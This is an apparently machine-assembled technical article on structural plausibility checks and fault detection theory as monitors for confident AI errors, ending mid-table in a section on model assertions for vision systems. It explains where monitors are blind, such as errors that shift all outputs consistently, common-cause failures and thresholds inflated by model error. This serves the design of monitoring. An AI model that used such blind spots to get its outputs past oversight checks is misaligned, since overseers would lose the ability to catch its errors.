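# Structural plausibility checks as a monitor for anomalous AI outputs

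## What a structural plausibility check is

A structural plausibility check tests whether an AI system's output has the properties that every correct output should have. It ignores how confident the system is. Engineers often call these tests sanity checks, and they use them where errors have serious consequences and the system is hard to inspect.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for people who build or audit AI applications, gives an example. A perception system, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h. A monitor flags the estimate as dubious, and a redundant unit verifies it. The catalogue doesn't specify the monitor's rule, but it could be a simple speed limit, such as flagging any pedestrian faster than 20 km/h. This rule works the same way whether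 the system was 51 or 99 per cent confident in its estimate. It doesn't show why the estimate is so high. The object may be a cyclist, the distance measurement may be off, or the pedestrian may really be sprinting.

### Confident errors

The errors that matter most here are confident errors. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) defines these as wrong answers for which the model's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any answer, is at or above a threshold fixed in advance. In a classifier, that probability usually comes from the softmax function, a last step that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but the softmax function does not guarantee that they match how often the network is right.

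A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p, so about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer design was close to calibrated. They attribute this gap to training. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers, so confidence keeps rising after accuracy on those images has levelled off. Dividing the raw scores by a single constant, called temperature scaling, removed much of the gap.

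Newer neural networks are not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three later designs were underconfident on familiar kinds of image. It also found that the standard corrections made one network's calibration worse on badly corrupted images.

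Language models vary just as much. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. The best two scored 0.103. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. In the legal test in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), ChatGPT was wrong while rating its confidence at nine or more out of ten in 6.7 per cent of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0 per cent and Meta AI in 31.7 per cent.

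*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 finance and insurance questions, and made the test harder by mixing the relevant documents with irrelevant ones in a folder. The models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence rating, and in 120 of these (72 per cent) the rating was 80 or more out of 100. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, and a provisional rescoring lowers the share to about half.

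Better calibration would help, but it would not eliminate confident errors. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.95 gets about 50 of them wrong, and the confidence score cannot distinguish those 50 from the other 950. The plant-disease classifier in *CropCop* (2026) is an example. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 1.58 percentage points on its internal test, yet 82 of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95, and 18 of those were above 0.99. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) recalibrated every classifier before searching for confident errors, so that poor calibration could not explain what it found.

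The usual safeguard is to reject any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, point out that this misses confident errors, which by definition are above the threshold. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence in some class approaches 1 as inputs move further from the training data in almost any direction, under a mild condition. Neither temperature scaling nor a reject option detects such cases. The proof assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are limited to a fixed range.

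There is only weak evidence that a small disturbance would expose a model's confident errors. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) found that a small commercial model was confidently wrong on 21 per cent of 532 yes-or-no questions. Okutomi then gave a sample of the questions to three other models, added slight noise to the input and measured how far their internal states moved. The states did not move clearly more for questions the first model had got confidently wrong than for those it had got confidently right. This evidence is indirect because the errors came from one model and the disturbance test used others, but it is a reason to look for signs of error outside the system's own certainty.

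### The parts of a monitor

A structural monitor has five parts: the output, the expectation, the comparison, the alarm and the response. In the pedestrian example, the output is the estimate of 35 km/h, and the expectation is that pedestrians stay below 20 km/h. The comparison subtracts 20 from 35, the alarm goes off because the result is above zero, and the response is to use the redundant unit. At the comparison step, many monitors compute a residual, a number that should be near zero when nothing is wrong, and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold.

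Here, a structural expectation is a property that every correct output should have, stated without using the monitored system's own confidence. It has to come from outside that system. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, describes a monitor that compares outputs with prescriptions written by people, and distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection, in which a program learns from data what is normal and flags departures. The learned norm is another statistical model of the same process, and might repeat the first model's mistakes. It also tends to flag rare outputs, which can be correct.

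The comparison is usually easy. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, count checking outputs against threshold values among the things engineers already know how to do. They find it harder to specify what should count as abnormal, because a monitor will not capture every consequence its designers failed to foresee.

### Where expectations come from

Some expectations are exact laws. The items on an invoice add up to the total, and a chemical equation has as many carbon atoms on the right as on the left. These laws are certain, but a check can apply them incorrectly. If it ignores a discount on an invoice or a leak in a tank, a correct report will fail to balance.

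Physical limits are nearly as safe, provided they really are limits, but they tend to be wide. The fastest sprinters exceed 40 km/h, so a limit set at what a human body can do would let the 35 km/h pedestrian through. Designers of self-driving cars have the same problem when choosing a safe speed. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) describes an example from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, in which a pedestrian might run out from between parked cars at the greatest speed physically possible. The car would have to pass at less than 1 m/s, even with five metres of clearance, which Mobileye called too defensive. In practice, people therefore tend to replace the true limit with a tighter one that describes ordinary behaviour, so a value outside the limit is no longer certain to be wrong.

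Checking how values change over time can catch some of the errors that wide limits miss. Suppose the system reports the pedestrian moving at 5 km/h in one frame and at 35 km/h a tenth of a second later. A person can run at either speed, but no runner can accelerate at the implied rate of about 83 m/s², more than eight times the acceleration due to gravity. Other patterns are less reliable signs of error. Objects do not cease to exist between frames, but they can pass out of view behind a van, so a check that flags every disappearance will flag many correct reports.

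The last source is belief about how the world usually behaves. *PEDRA* (2025) collects published measurements of unobstructed human walking, which range from 0.8 to 1.6 m/s and average about 1.3, and uses them to judge AI-generated video. In one scene the pedestrians moved at 2.43 m/s, apparently because the generator had drawn them too large for their surroundings. People can easily jog at that speed, so a check based on physical limits would have missed the mistake. A check based on usual walking speeds catches it, but would also flag a real jogger.

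Exact laws are certain and physical limits are nearly so. Patterns over time range from certain to unreliable, and beliefs about usual behaviour can be false. Checks based on less certain expectations often catch more errors, but they also flag correct outputs that are unusual. Whoever writes a check has to decide how many of these false alarms to accept in order to catch the extra errors.

### What the check is not

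A second-source check compares the output with a separate measurement or computation of the same thing. In the pedestrian example, the redundant unit is the second source, and the structural check is used only to decide when to consult it. A second source can reveal errors that look ordinary. If the system reports 5 km/h for a person who is standing still, a speed limit will not flag the error, but a radar might. An error that satisfies a check's expectation leaves the residual unchanged, so that check cannot detect it, however harmful it is.

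Both kinds of check depend on independence, the degree to which the check and the monitored system fail for different reasons. The opposite is common-cause failure, in which a single cause produces the error and makes the check miss it. For example, if a network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the check doesn't apply the speed limit for pedestrians.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check whether an input resembles the training data. Poretschkin and colleagues cover them in a separate chapter, using the example of a voice assistant that receives speech in a language it was not built for. A system can still answer an unfamiliar input correctly or get a familiar one wrong. Scholz and colleagues note that telling near inputs from far ones does not prove any improvement on data inside the training distribution, where confident errors also occur.

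Full verification goes further than either, because it can show that an answer is right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a language model attack open conjectures in geometry and put its solutions into Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The model had given itself an average chance of 0.617 on the 87 problems that counted, and it solved nine. Nobody had to rely on its confidence, since Lean accepts a proof or does not. (For some of the harder results the Lean files take certain geometric facts as given.)

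Even so, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Two further answers were correct for the questions as written but useless for what the researchers had meant to ask. In one, the wording allowed a constant to be zero, which made the equation impose no real condition. A structural check offers much less than Lean does. An output that fails an exact expectation is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in ways the check doesn't look for. However, the check also works for pedestrians, invoices and radar tracks, for which nobody can write a proof.

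### Detection power and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. Detection power is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
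| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The check flags 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, a detection power of 60 per cent, and 19 of the 950 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. About three in five alarms are genuine. If the system improves until only 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the check stays the same, it will flag 3 wrong outputs and about 20 correct ones. Roughly seven alarms in eight will then be false because errors are rarer, and the people who answer the alarms may well stop believing them.

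Detection power and false alarm rate mean little on their own. A check that flagged outputs at random would have equal rates, so the two need to be compared. Scholz and colleagues trained a second network to predict where a classifier of clothing images would do badly. This is a learned monitor rather than a structural check, but it illustrates the point. It intercepted 988 of the classifier's 1,196 errors, a detection power of 83 per cent, but also rejected 2,721 of the 8,804 images the classifier labelled correctly, a false alarm rate of 31 per cent.

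Adding checks raises both. Ten independent checks that each flag 2 per cent of correct outputs will together flag about 18 per cent of them. Shen and colleagues warn that false alarms from many metrics can overwhelm the engineers who review them.

### The question and the evidence

The usefulness of a structural plausibility check against confident errors depends on how many of them break an expectation that someone could have written down beforehand, and on how many correct outputs break it too. A confidence threshold catches none of these errors, so a check that catches even a modest share of them would help if it raises few false alarms.

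Fault detection theory, the branch of engineering that infers faults from residuals, can establish which errors a given check would miss at any threshold. Controlled experiments on AI outputs are the best source for the two rates, because the experimenter knows the right answer for every output, though planted errors may be easier to spot than those that arise in use. Aircraft, spacecraft and medical machines have carried built-in checks for decades, and their record shows how such checks behave under real failures. But investigators mostly write reports when something has gone wrong, and errors that a check caught without incident are seldom counted.

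The false alarms of nuclear early-warning systems involved no AI, but they are relevant because officers had to judge machine reports of an attack partly by whether the reports matched what they expected an attack to look like. Expectations of this kind are the least certain. The cases are few, and no missile attack ever came, so we cannot tell from them how often the same reasoning would have dismissed a true warning.

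## Fault detection theory: residuals, thresholds and undetectable errors

Engineers developed fault detection theory for machines whose sensors and motors can fail without warning, at first mainly aircraft. The obvious safeguard is physical redundancy, where engineers fit several copies of a sensor and compare their readings. Analytical redundancy replaces the extra copies with calculation, using known laws to work out what one reading should be from the others and comparing the result with the actual reading. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, traces the mathematical form of the idea to 1977, when Potter and Suman defined parity equations. The readings satisfy these equations as long as nothing has failed, so each equation expresses a structural expectation in algebra.

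Hu and Seiler point out that an aviation authority can certify physically redundant sensors from the known failure rates of the hardware, but with analytical redundancy the reliability of the system also depends on the detection algorithm. Certification therefore requires working out how often the algorithm will miss faults and raise false alarms. For linear systems, in which every output is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities plus noise of a known kind, the theory gives both rates.

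### The parity-space residual

Suppose a system reports several numbers at once, collected in a list y. They depend on a smaller set of unknown true quantities x, which engineers call the state. A matrix C records how strongly each output depends on each part of the state:

y = Cx + v + f

Here v is noise, the small random error that even correct outputs contain, and f is the fault, which is zero when nothing is wrong. The monitor receives y and knows C. It doesn't know x, so it can't subtract Cx and look at the remainder. The designer gets round this by choosing a matrix W for which WC = 0. Multiplying both sides by W gives

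r = Wy = WCx + Wv + Wf = Wv + Wf

The unknown state has dropped out, leaving the residual r, which contains only noise in a healthy system and shifts by Wf when there is a fault. A suitable W exists whenever there are more outputs than unknowns, and each extra output provides one more independent check. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, has extra equations when it picks up more satellites than it needs to calculate its position.

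Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985) explain residuals geometrically in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*. If two sensors measure the same quantity on different scales, so that y2 = a·y1, all healthy readings lie on a straight line through the origin when y2 is plotted against y1. The true value determines only where on the line they fall. The residual y2 − a·y1 measures how far a pair of readings lies from the line.

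A slightly larger example has three outputs. Two pipes merge into a third, y1 and y2 are the measured flows in the two feeder pipes, and y3 is the measured flow after the junction. Apart from noise, correct readings obey y3 = y1 + y2. The state consists of the two true feeder flows, so the rows of C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The choice W = (1, 1, −1)/√3 satisfies WC = 0, and the residual is

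r = (y1 + y2 − y3)/√3

Dividing by √3 is a convenience that gives the residual a standard deviation of 1 when the noise in each reading is independent and has a standard deviation of 1.

The designer can now set a threshold. If the noise follows the normal distribution, a healthy residual exceeds 1.96 in size 5 per cent of the time and 3.29 in size 0.1 per cent of the time. An error of 5 in y3 alone moves the centre of the residual from 0 to −5/√3, or about −2.89. The residual then exceeds 1.96 in size about 82 per cent of the time, but exceeds 3.29 only about 34 per cent.

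| Error in (y1, y2, y3) | Shift in residual | Flagged at a 5% false alarm rate | Flagged at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | −1.15 | 21% | 2% |
| (0, 0, 5) | −2.89 | 82% | 34% |
| (0, 0, 10) | −5.77 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| (5, 0, 5) | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |

Once the designer chooses the false alarm rate, the detection power depends on the size of the error and the amount of noise. Better instruments reduce the noise, which allows both fewer false alarms and higher detection power. Halving the noise would make an error of 5 as easy to detect as an error of 10 is in the table.

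A monitor can combine several residuals into one number. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, rescales them so that their noise is independent and has unit variance, then adds their squares. With two residuals and no fault, the sum exceeds h² with probability e^(−h²/2), so a false alarm rate of 5 per cent requires h² to be about 5.99.

A single residual cannot show which output is wrong. In the pipe example, a reading that is 5 too high in y1 or y2, or 5 too low in y3, shifts r by +2.89. Finding the faulty instrument takes more relations. *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) describes a voting scheme in which every component appears in at least one relation and is absent from at least one other. When a component fails, the relations that include it break and the others hold, so the component common to all the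 broken relations must be the faulty one.

The size and sign of the residuals can also help identify the faulty instrument. Suppose a fourth instrument measures the difference between the feeder flows, y4 = y1 − y2, which adds a second residual, y1 − y2 − y4. A fault in y3 changes only the first residual, and a fault in y4 changes only the second. A fault in y1 shifts both residuals in the same direction, while a fault in y2 shifts them in opposite directions.

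### Errors that no threshold can catch

The last row of the table, the error (5, 0, 5), is the most important one for judging plausibility checks. The first feeder reading is 5 too high and so is the reading after the junction, so the sum still balances. This happens with every fault that has the form f = Cd, where d is any false change in the state. The residual gains Wf = WCd = 0, and the outputs become

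y = Cx + v + Cd = C(x + d) + v

When a fault adds Cd to the outputs, they are exactly what a healthy system would produce if its true state were x + d. The set of all such faults is the range of C. Their size doesn't affect detection, so an error of (5000, 0, 5000) passes as often as one of (5, 0, 5). Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because it raises the alarm rate on correct outputs by the same amount as on these faulty ones.

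With the fourth instrument in place, the error (5, 0, 5, 0) fails the new check, because y1 − y2 has risen by 5 and y4 has not. The error (5, 0, 5, 5) still passes. Each added instrument makes it less likely that unrelated faults will line up by accident, but does not protect against a single cause that distorts all the outputs together exactly as a real change in the flow would.

Real systems also have disturbances, such as wind, that should not affect the residual. W must then cancel their effect as well as that of the state, so the monitor can no longer detect faults that affect the outputs in the same way as wind. Nyberg proved that, for linear systems in general, some residual unaffected by the state and the disturbances can detect a fault if and only if the fault affects the outputs in a way that no combination of state and disturbances could. This condition is a property of the system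 and its sensors. If it fails, no linear residual will detect the fault without also responding to the state or the disturbances.

Gustafsson's simulation of an F-16 fighter includes an undetectable fault. The simulation modelled the aircraft's vertical motion, with three possible faults in the controls and three in the sensors, and Gustafsson set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The monitor correctly identified four of the faults at least 96 per cent of the time and a faulty speed sensor 72 per cent of the time. It flagged an offset in the altitude sensor only 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it flagged a healthy aircraft. Nothing else in the simulation measured absolute height, so a sensor reading one metre too high gave the same data as an aircraft flying one metre higher.

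Gustafsson also tried learning a residual from recorded data instead of deriving it from the equations of flight. He used principal component analysis, which separates the directions in which the readings vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. The learned residual did nearly as well as the derived one on the other faults and again flagged the altitude fault 5 per cent of the time. Although learning can find relations that nobody has written down, it still can't make up for a missing measurement.

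A monitor can detect some faults only briefly. Nyberg calls a fault strongly detectable if a constant fault can produce a lasting residual, and weakly detectable if the residual always returns to zero. In a model of an inverted pendulum with three sensors, a fault in the first sensor is only weakly detectable, because the quantity it measures doesn't affect how anything else in the model changes. After the initial jump, a constant offset looks like a pendulum standing in a different place. Chen and Patton asked in 1994 whether a better residual could detect this fault permanently, and Nyberg's result shows that none can.

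### Checks over time

Chow distinguishes direct redundancy, which relates readings taken at the same moment, from temporal redundancy, which relates readings taken at different moments. Temporal redundancy lets a monitor check even a single sensor. If an object moves in a straight line at constant speed and a sensor reports its position once a second, any three successive readings should satisfy

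y(k) − 2y(k−1) + y(k−2) = 0

The unknowns are the object's starting position and speed, so three readings leave one spare equation to check them. This check can't detect a constant offset in the readings, which looks like a different starting position, or a steadily growing offset, which looks like a different speed.

*Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) gives the general method. The monitor stacks the outputs from several moments into one list and subtracts the effect of known commands, such as a pilot's control inputs. Without noise or faults, the remainder equals a larger matrix times the state at the start of the window, because the equations of motion determine the later states. The designer then looks for a W that cancels this larger matrix. Longer windows provide more checks. Gustafsson's F-16 had three outputs and five unknown states,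 too few outputs for any check at a single moment, but a window of three moments gave nine readings and so four independent residuals.

The same relation can produce quite different residuals. Chow shows this with an aircraft's velocity v and acceleration a, which obey v(k+1) = v(k) + T·a(k), where T is the time between readings. The first residual applies the relation directly to neighbouring readings:

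r₁(k) = v(k) − v(k−1) − T·a(k−1)

The second method takes one velocity reading at the start, adds up the measured accelerations to predict every later velocity, and compares each prediction with the sensor. The third does the same but corrects the prediction at each step by a fraction h of the latest residual. Chow's formulas, with readings every 0.1 seconds and h = 0.1, show how much the choice of method matters.

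| Residual | Velocity sensor reads 2 m/s too high | Accelerometer reads 0.5 m/s² too high |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring readings | 2 for one step, then 0 | 0.05 at every step |
| Prediction without correction | 2 at every step | grows by 0.05 per step, to 5 after 10 seconds |
| Prediction with correction | starts at 2, falls to 0.7 after 1 second | levels off at 0.5 |

(The table gives the size of the shift in each residual and ignores noise.) The velocity fault shows up only once in the first residual. A frame-to-frame check on a pedestrian's reported speed has the same weakness: it flags the jump from 5 to 35 km/h, but if the system keeps reporting 35, the later frames agree with one another. With the uncorrected prediction, the evidence of the fault remains indefinitely, but the accelerometer's noise also accumulates, so the prediction needs periodic resets. The corrected prediction keeps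 the noise within bounds but gradually absorbs the velocity fault into its estimate.

The corrected prediction is a simple observer. An observer is a running model of the system that predicts the next outputs and compares them with the real ones. It uses the difference as a residual and to update its estimate of the state. The Kalman filter, the best-known example, sets the size of the correction according to the noise. Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky (1986), in *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, found that parity checks over a fixed window left little freedom to suppress noise, and that the observers then in use could separate only some combinations of faults. They developed a more general design that avoids both limits.

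The detectability condition applies to all of these designs. Nyberg proved that every linear residual that cancels the state and the disturbances is a parity equation followed by a filter. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) restates the matching formula for observers, r = R(M̂y − N̂u), where u is the known commands and R is a filter the designer can choose. The filter can smooth the residual or make it respond faster, but it can't recover an error that the expression in brackets has cancelled.

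Small, lasting errors call for a monitor with a memory. The cumulative sum is the standard method. With the residual measured in standard deviations, the monitor computes

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. In a healthy system r averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 at each step keeps pulling the sum back to zero. If a fault shifts r upwards by one standard deviation, the sum climbs by about 0.5 per step and reaches the threshold after about 10 steps on average. False alarms come about once in 940 steps, assuming that the noise is normal and independent from one step to the next. A test of single readings with the same false alarm rate would need about 52 steps on average to catch this fault. (A second sum, with the sign of r reversed, catches downward shifts.)

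The cumulative sum is slower to detect large errors. A shift of five standard deviations exceeds the single-reading threshold on the first reading about 97 per cent of the time, while the cumulative sum usually needs a second reading. Chow describes this conflict between speed and accuracy as unavoidable, since a monitor that reacts quickly to sudden changes also reacts to noise. In Gustafsson's model of an electric motor, a cheaper velocity sensor with ten times the noise variance raised the chance of identifying the wrong component as faulty from 0.5 to 5 per cent. A longer window could compensate for the extra noise, but it would delay the alarm.

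### When the model is wrong

All these rates assume that C is correct. If the true relation uses a slightly different matrix C′, a healthy system produces the residual WC′x + Wv, where WC′x is no longer zero. This term grows with the state x, so a check may perform well in testing and fail later, when x is larger.

In the pipe example, suppose the instrument after the junction reads 2 per cent high, which is within its specification and so does not count as a fault. When the total flow is 25, the discrepancy is 0.5 and the false alarm rate rises only from 5 to 6 per cent. When the flow is 250, the discrepancy is 5. The residual then behaves as it does with an error of 5 in y3, and the monitor raises an alarm on about 82 per cent of healthy readings.

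One remedy is to use only relations that are certain. In Chow's aircraft example, acceleration depends on velocity through aerodynamic forces, but engineers know that function only from measurements, and it can be quite inaccurate. Acceleration is also the rate at which velocity changes, which is true for any aircraft. A residual built on this second relation is unaffected by errors in the aerodynamic model, but the designer gives up whatever the less certain relation could have revealed. The idea came from a project on the sensors of the F-8 aircraft, which Chow, Lou and colleagues considered by far the most successful flight test of such methods up to 1984.

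When no relation is exact, the designer can look for the least bad one. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, treat this as a minimax problem. For each candidate check, the designer finds the largest residual that any plausible model parameters could produce in a healthy system, then chooses the check for which this residual is smallest. This is hard to compute. Lou and colleagues instead use a finite list of possible models and rank all the checks from most to least reliable with the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. They note that usually no check is perfect for every model on the list.

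The check whose residual stays smallest across the plausible models may still be useless, because its residual may hardly respond to anything, including the fault. Lou and colleagues therefore add a second criterion for cases where the designer knows what the fault would look like. It favors checks whose residual is small in healthy systems and large in faulty ones. It also lets them count how many checks are worth using for that fault, which can be zero if healthy and faulty systems can produce the same readings.

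Raising the threshold also makes the check miss more errors. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent even when the third instrument reads 2 per cent high and the flow is 250, the pipe monitor needs a threshold of about 4.53 instead of 1.96. An error of 5 in an otherwise accurate instrument then triggers an alarm only 5 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent and no more often than the false alarm rate the threshold was set to allow. A threshold that rises with the flow would limit this loss to high flows, where the model error matters.

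*Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) starts from the premise that uncertain disturbances cause both false alarms and missed faults.

Gustafsson warns that a residual learned from data by principal component analysis can grow and cause a false alarm when the system enters an operating condition that the training data did not cover. Theoretical thresholds may also not suit learned residuals. In the motor example, the theoretical threshold for a set of four residuals was 9.49, but the learned version needed 14.1 to bring false alarms on fault-free data down to about the intended 5 per cent.

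### Rare errors

As the earlier example of 1,000 outputs showed, a smaller share of alarms is real when errors are rarer. Bayes' rule gives that share for any check. If q is the share of outputs that are wrong, D the detection power and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = Dq / (Dq + F(1 − q))

When a check has a detection power of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 45 per cent of its alarms are real if 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, but only about 7 per cent are real if 0.1 per cent are wrong. In the second case, catching every error at the same false alarm rate would raise the share of real alarms only to about 9 per cent. Reducing the false alarm rate to about 0.08 per cent instead would help much more, making half of the alarms real.

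This changes which threshold looks best. Suppose that 1 per cent of the pipe readings contain an error of 5 in y3 and the rest are correct. At the 5 per cent false alarm rate, the monitor catches 82 per cent of the errors, but only about 14 per cent of its alarms are real. At the 0.1 per cent rate, about 78 per cent of the alarms are real, but the monitor misses two thirds of the errors. The 5 per cent rate may be better if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as reading an instrument again, but probably not if it means shutting down a plant.

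Passing the check is also evidence that an output is correct. With 80 per cent power, a 1 per cent false alarm rate and 1 per cent of outputs wrong, an output that passes has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong. But this calculation requires the power to be measured over every kind of error that occurs. If half of the errors lie in the range of C, the check flags those only at the false alarm rate, and its overall power drops to about 40 per cent. The chance that a passed output is wrong is then 0.6 per cent. Someone who had measured the power only on detectable errors would still calculate 0.2 per cent.

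### What carries over to AI outputs

AI outputs seldom come with a known C or a known noise distribution. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note that control theory works with explicit equations, while a neural network holds its model of the world implicitly, in learned weights. They consider the step from explicit equations to learned weights much harder than the earlier step from continuous equations to digital computers. Monitors for AI systems, like control theory, aim to work on any system regardless of its internal design, but the paper calls the monitors' methods "less formal and more empirical". It proposes definitions and classes of AI system that could support a more formal approach, so it is better evidence that formal methods are lacking than of how to develop them.

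If an AI system has a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, a monitor can look for changes in that relation as a sign of trouble. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are supposed to adjust the relation to the context they receive. A monitor that treats every such change as a fault will raise false alarms, so the expected behaviour has to be defined from the task rather than from the system's past behaviour.

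The classical theory applies almost unchanged to the linear layers of a language model. These layers multiply their input by a known matrix, so the relation that a correct result must satisfy is also known, apart from rounding errors. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) studies checks on these layers for silent data corruption, meaning hardware errors that change a result without causing a crash. The experiments inject faults and compare the generated text with that of a fault-free run. Setting the threshold is still a problem because rounding errors act as noise. The checks also cover only the arithmetic, so they won't detect a false answer that the model has learned and computes correctly.

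For most outputs, people have to write the relations themselves, but they don't always need exact equations to find where checks are possible. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses structural analysis, which starts from a list of which variables appear in which equations. Any group with more equations than unknowns can yield a residual, and neural networks can approximate the unknown functions. A fault in a part of the system without extra equations is undetectable, however good the networks are.

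In *PIA* (2026), a language model reads a description of an industrial plant, with its pumps, tanks and valves, and proposes residuals. One might check that a pump's flow is zero when the pump is off, and another that the change in a tank's level equals the inflow minus the withdrawals. The residuals then run without the language model. During the design phase, a tool reports the detector's false alarm rate and lists the signals that no residual covers. This list doesn't capture every undetectable error, because a signal can appear in a residual and still be wrong in a way that leaves the residual at zero.

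Without a known noise distribution, the designer has to set the threshold from data. Assuming normal noise risks more false alarms than intended. If the residual has the same standard deviation but more frequent extreme values (a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for instance), a threshold meant to give 0.1 per cent false alarms gives about 1.1 per cent. Faulty examples are also often scarce. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) has no labelled faults for the individual subsystems, and suggests flagging a subsystem when its residual is more than two standard deviations above the average on data kept out of training. This would flag about 2.3 per cent of healthy cases if the residuals are normally distributed, but the share could be as high as 20 per cent for other distributions.

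It is safer to estimate the false alarm rate by counting alarms on outputs known to be correct. About 3,000 such outputs must pass without a single alarm before one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The result holds only for outputs like those in the sample.

The result about undetectable errors holds even when nothing is known about the noise, and it is especially relevant to AI. A broken sensor usually corrupts only one reading, the kind of error parity checks catch best. An AI system may instead misjudge the situation and derive all its outputs from that one mistake. The outputs then agree with one another, and the error is of the form Cd. Suppose a program reads an invoice with two items and a total, and misreads the first item as 15 instead of 10. If it also reads the total from the page, the items don't add up to the total and an exact check catches the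 error. If it calculates the total from the items it has read, the error is (5, 0, 5) and the check passes. Asking the program to report the printed total instead of its own sum makes this error detectable with almost no extra work.

Such a change is not always possible. A single camera can't easily distinguish an object from another one twice as large, twice as far away and moving twice as fast, because the two produce the same image. If a perception system mistakenly doubles the distance, it may double the size and speed as well, and every relation between the three will still hold. Only an expectation about the state itself could catch the error, such as a rule that cars are not eight metres long. In the theory's terms, this rule adds the absolute measurement that the simulated F-16 lacked, though a much less precise one. It will miss the error if the car is small enough that twice its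 length is still normal for a car.

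## Experiments on AI systems that interpret images and sensor data

Developers typically check the output of vision systems with rules such as "cars are not eight metres long". They have no equation linking an image to the correct list of objects in it, but they know some things that a correct list would never contain. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) calls such rules model assertions and reports tests of six of them on street video, driving data, television news and heart recordings.

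### Model assertions

A model assertion is a short program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, which is zero when nothing looks wrong. The name comes from the assertions programmers have long used to catch impossible values in ordinary software. Each of the six assertions took at most 60 lines of code.

The flicker rule checks for vehicles that vanish from a video and come back. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle in each frame. To link the boxes that belong to the same vehicle, the rule gives each new box an identifier and keeps it for as long as the box persists. Each identifier may change between present and absent at most once within a window of T seconds. A car driving into view changes once, but the rule flags a car that disappears and returns within the window because it changes twice. A companion rule, called appear, covers boxes that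 show up only briefly.

The flicker rule, like other checks on disappearances, raises a false alarm when a car passes briefly behind a lorry. It raises no alarm for a car that the detector never finds or permanently loses.

The multibox rule flags cases where three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. In one flagged scene, the detector had reported three trucks where there was only one. Real vehicles can overlap in an image when one stands behind another, so the rule is based on what traffic usually looks like, not on a physical limit.

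The agree rule compares the vehicles that one network finds in a camera image with those that another finds in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The rule projects the lidar boxes onto the image and counts those that overlap no camera box. This second-source check shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which. In one flagged scene, both were wrong because the camera network had missed a car and the lidar network had drawn too large a box around a truck. The paper's sample code checks only the lidar boxes, so it would not count a car that only the camera network reports.

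For each rule, Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand to find out how often the flags were correct.

| Rule | Expectation | Test data | Flagged cases with a real model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle does not vanish and return within T seconds | Street video | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle does not show up for less than T seconds | Street video | 88% |
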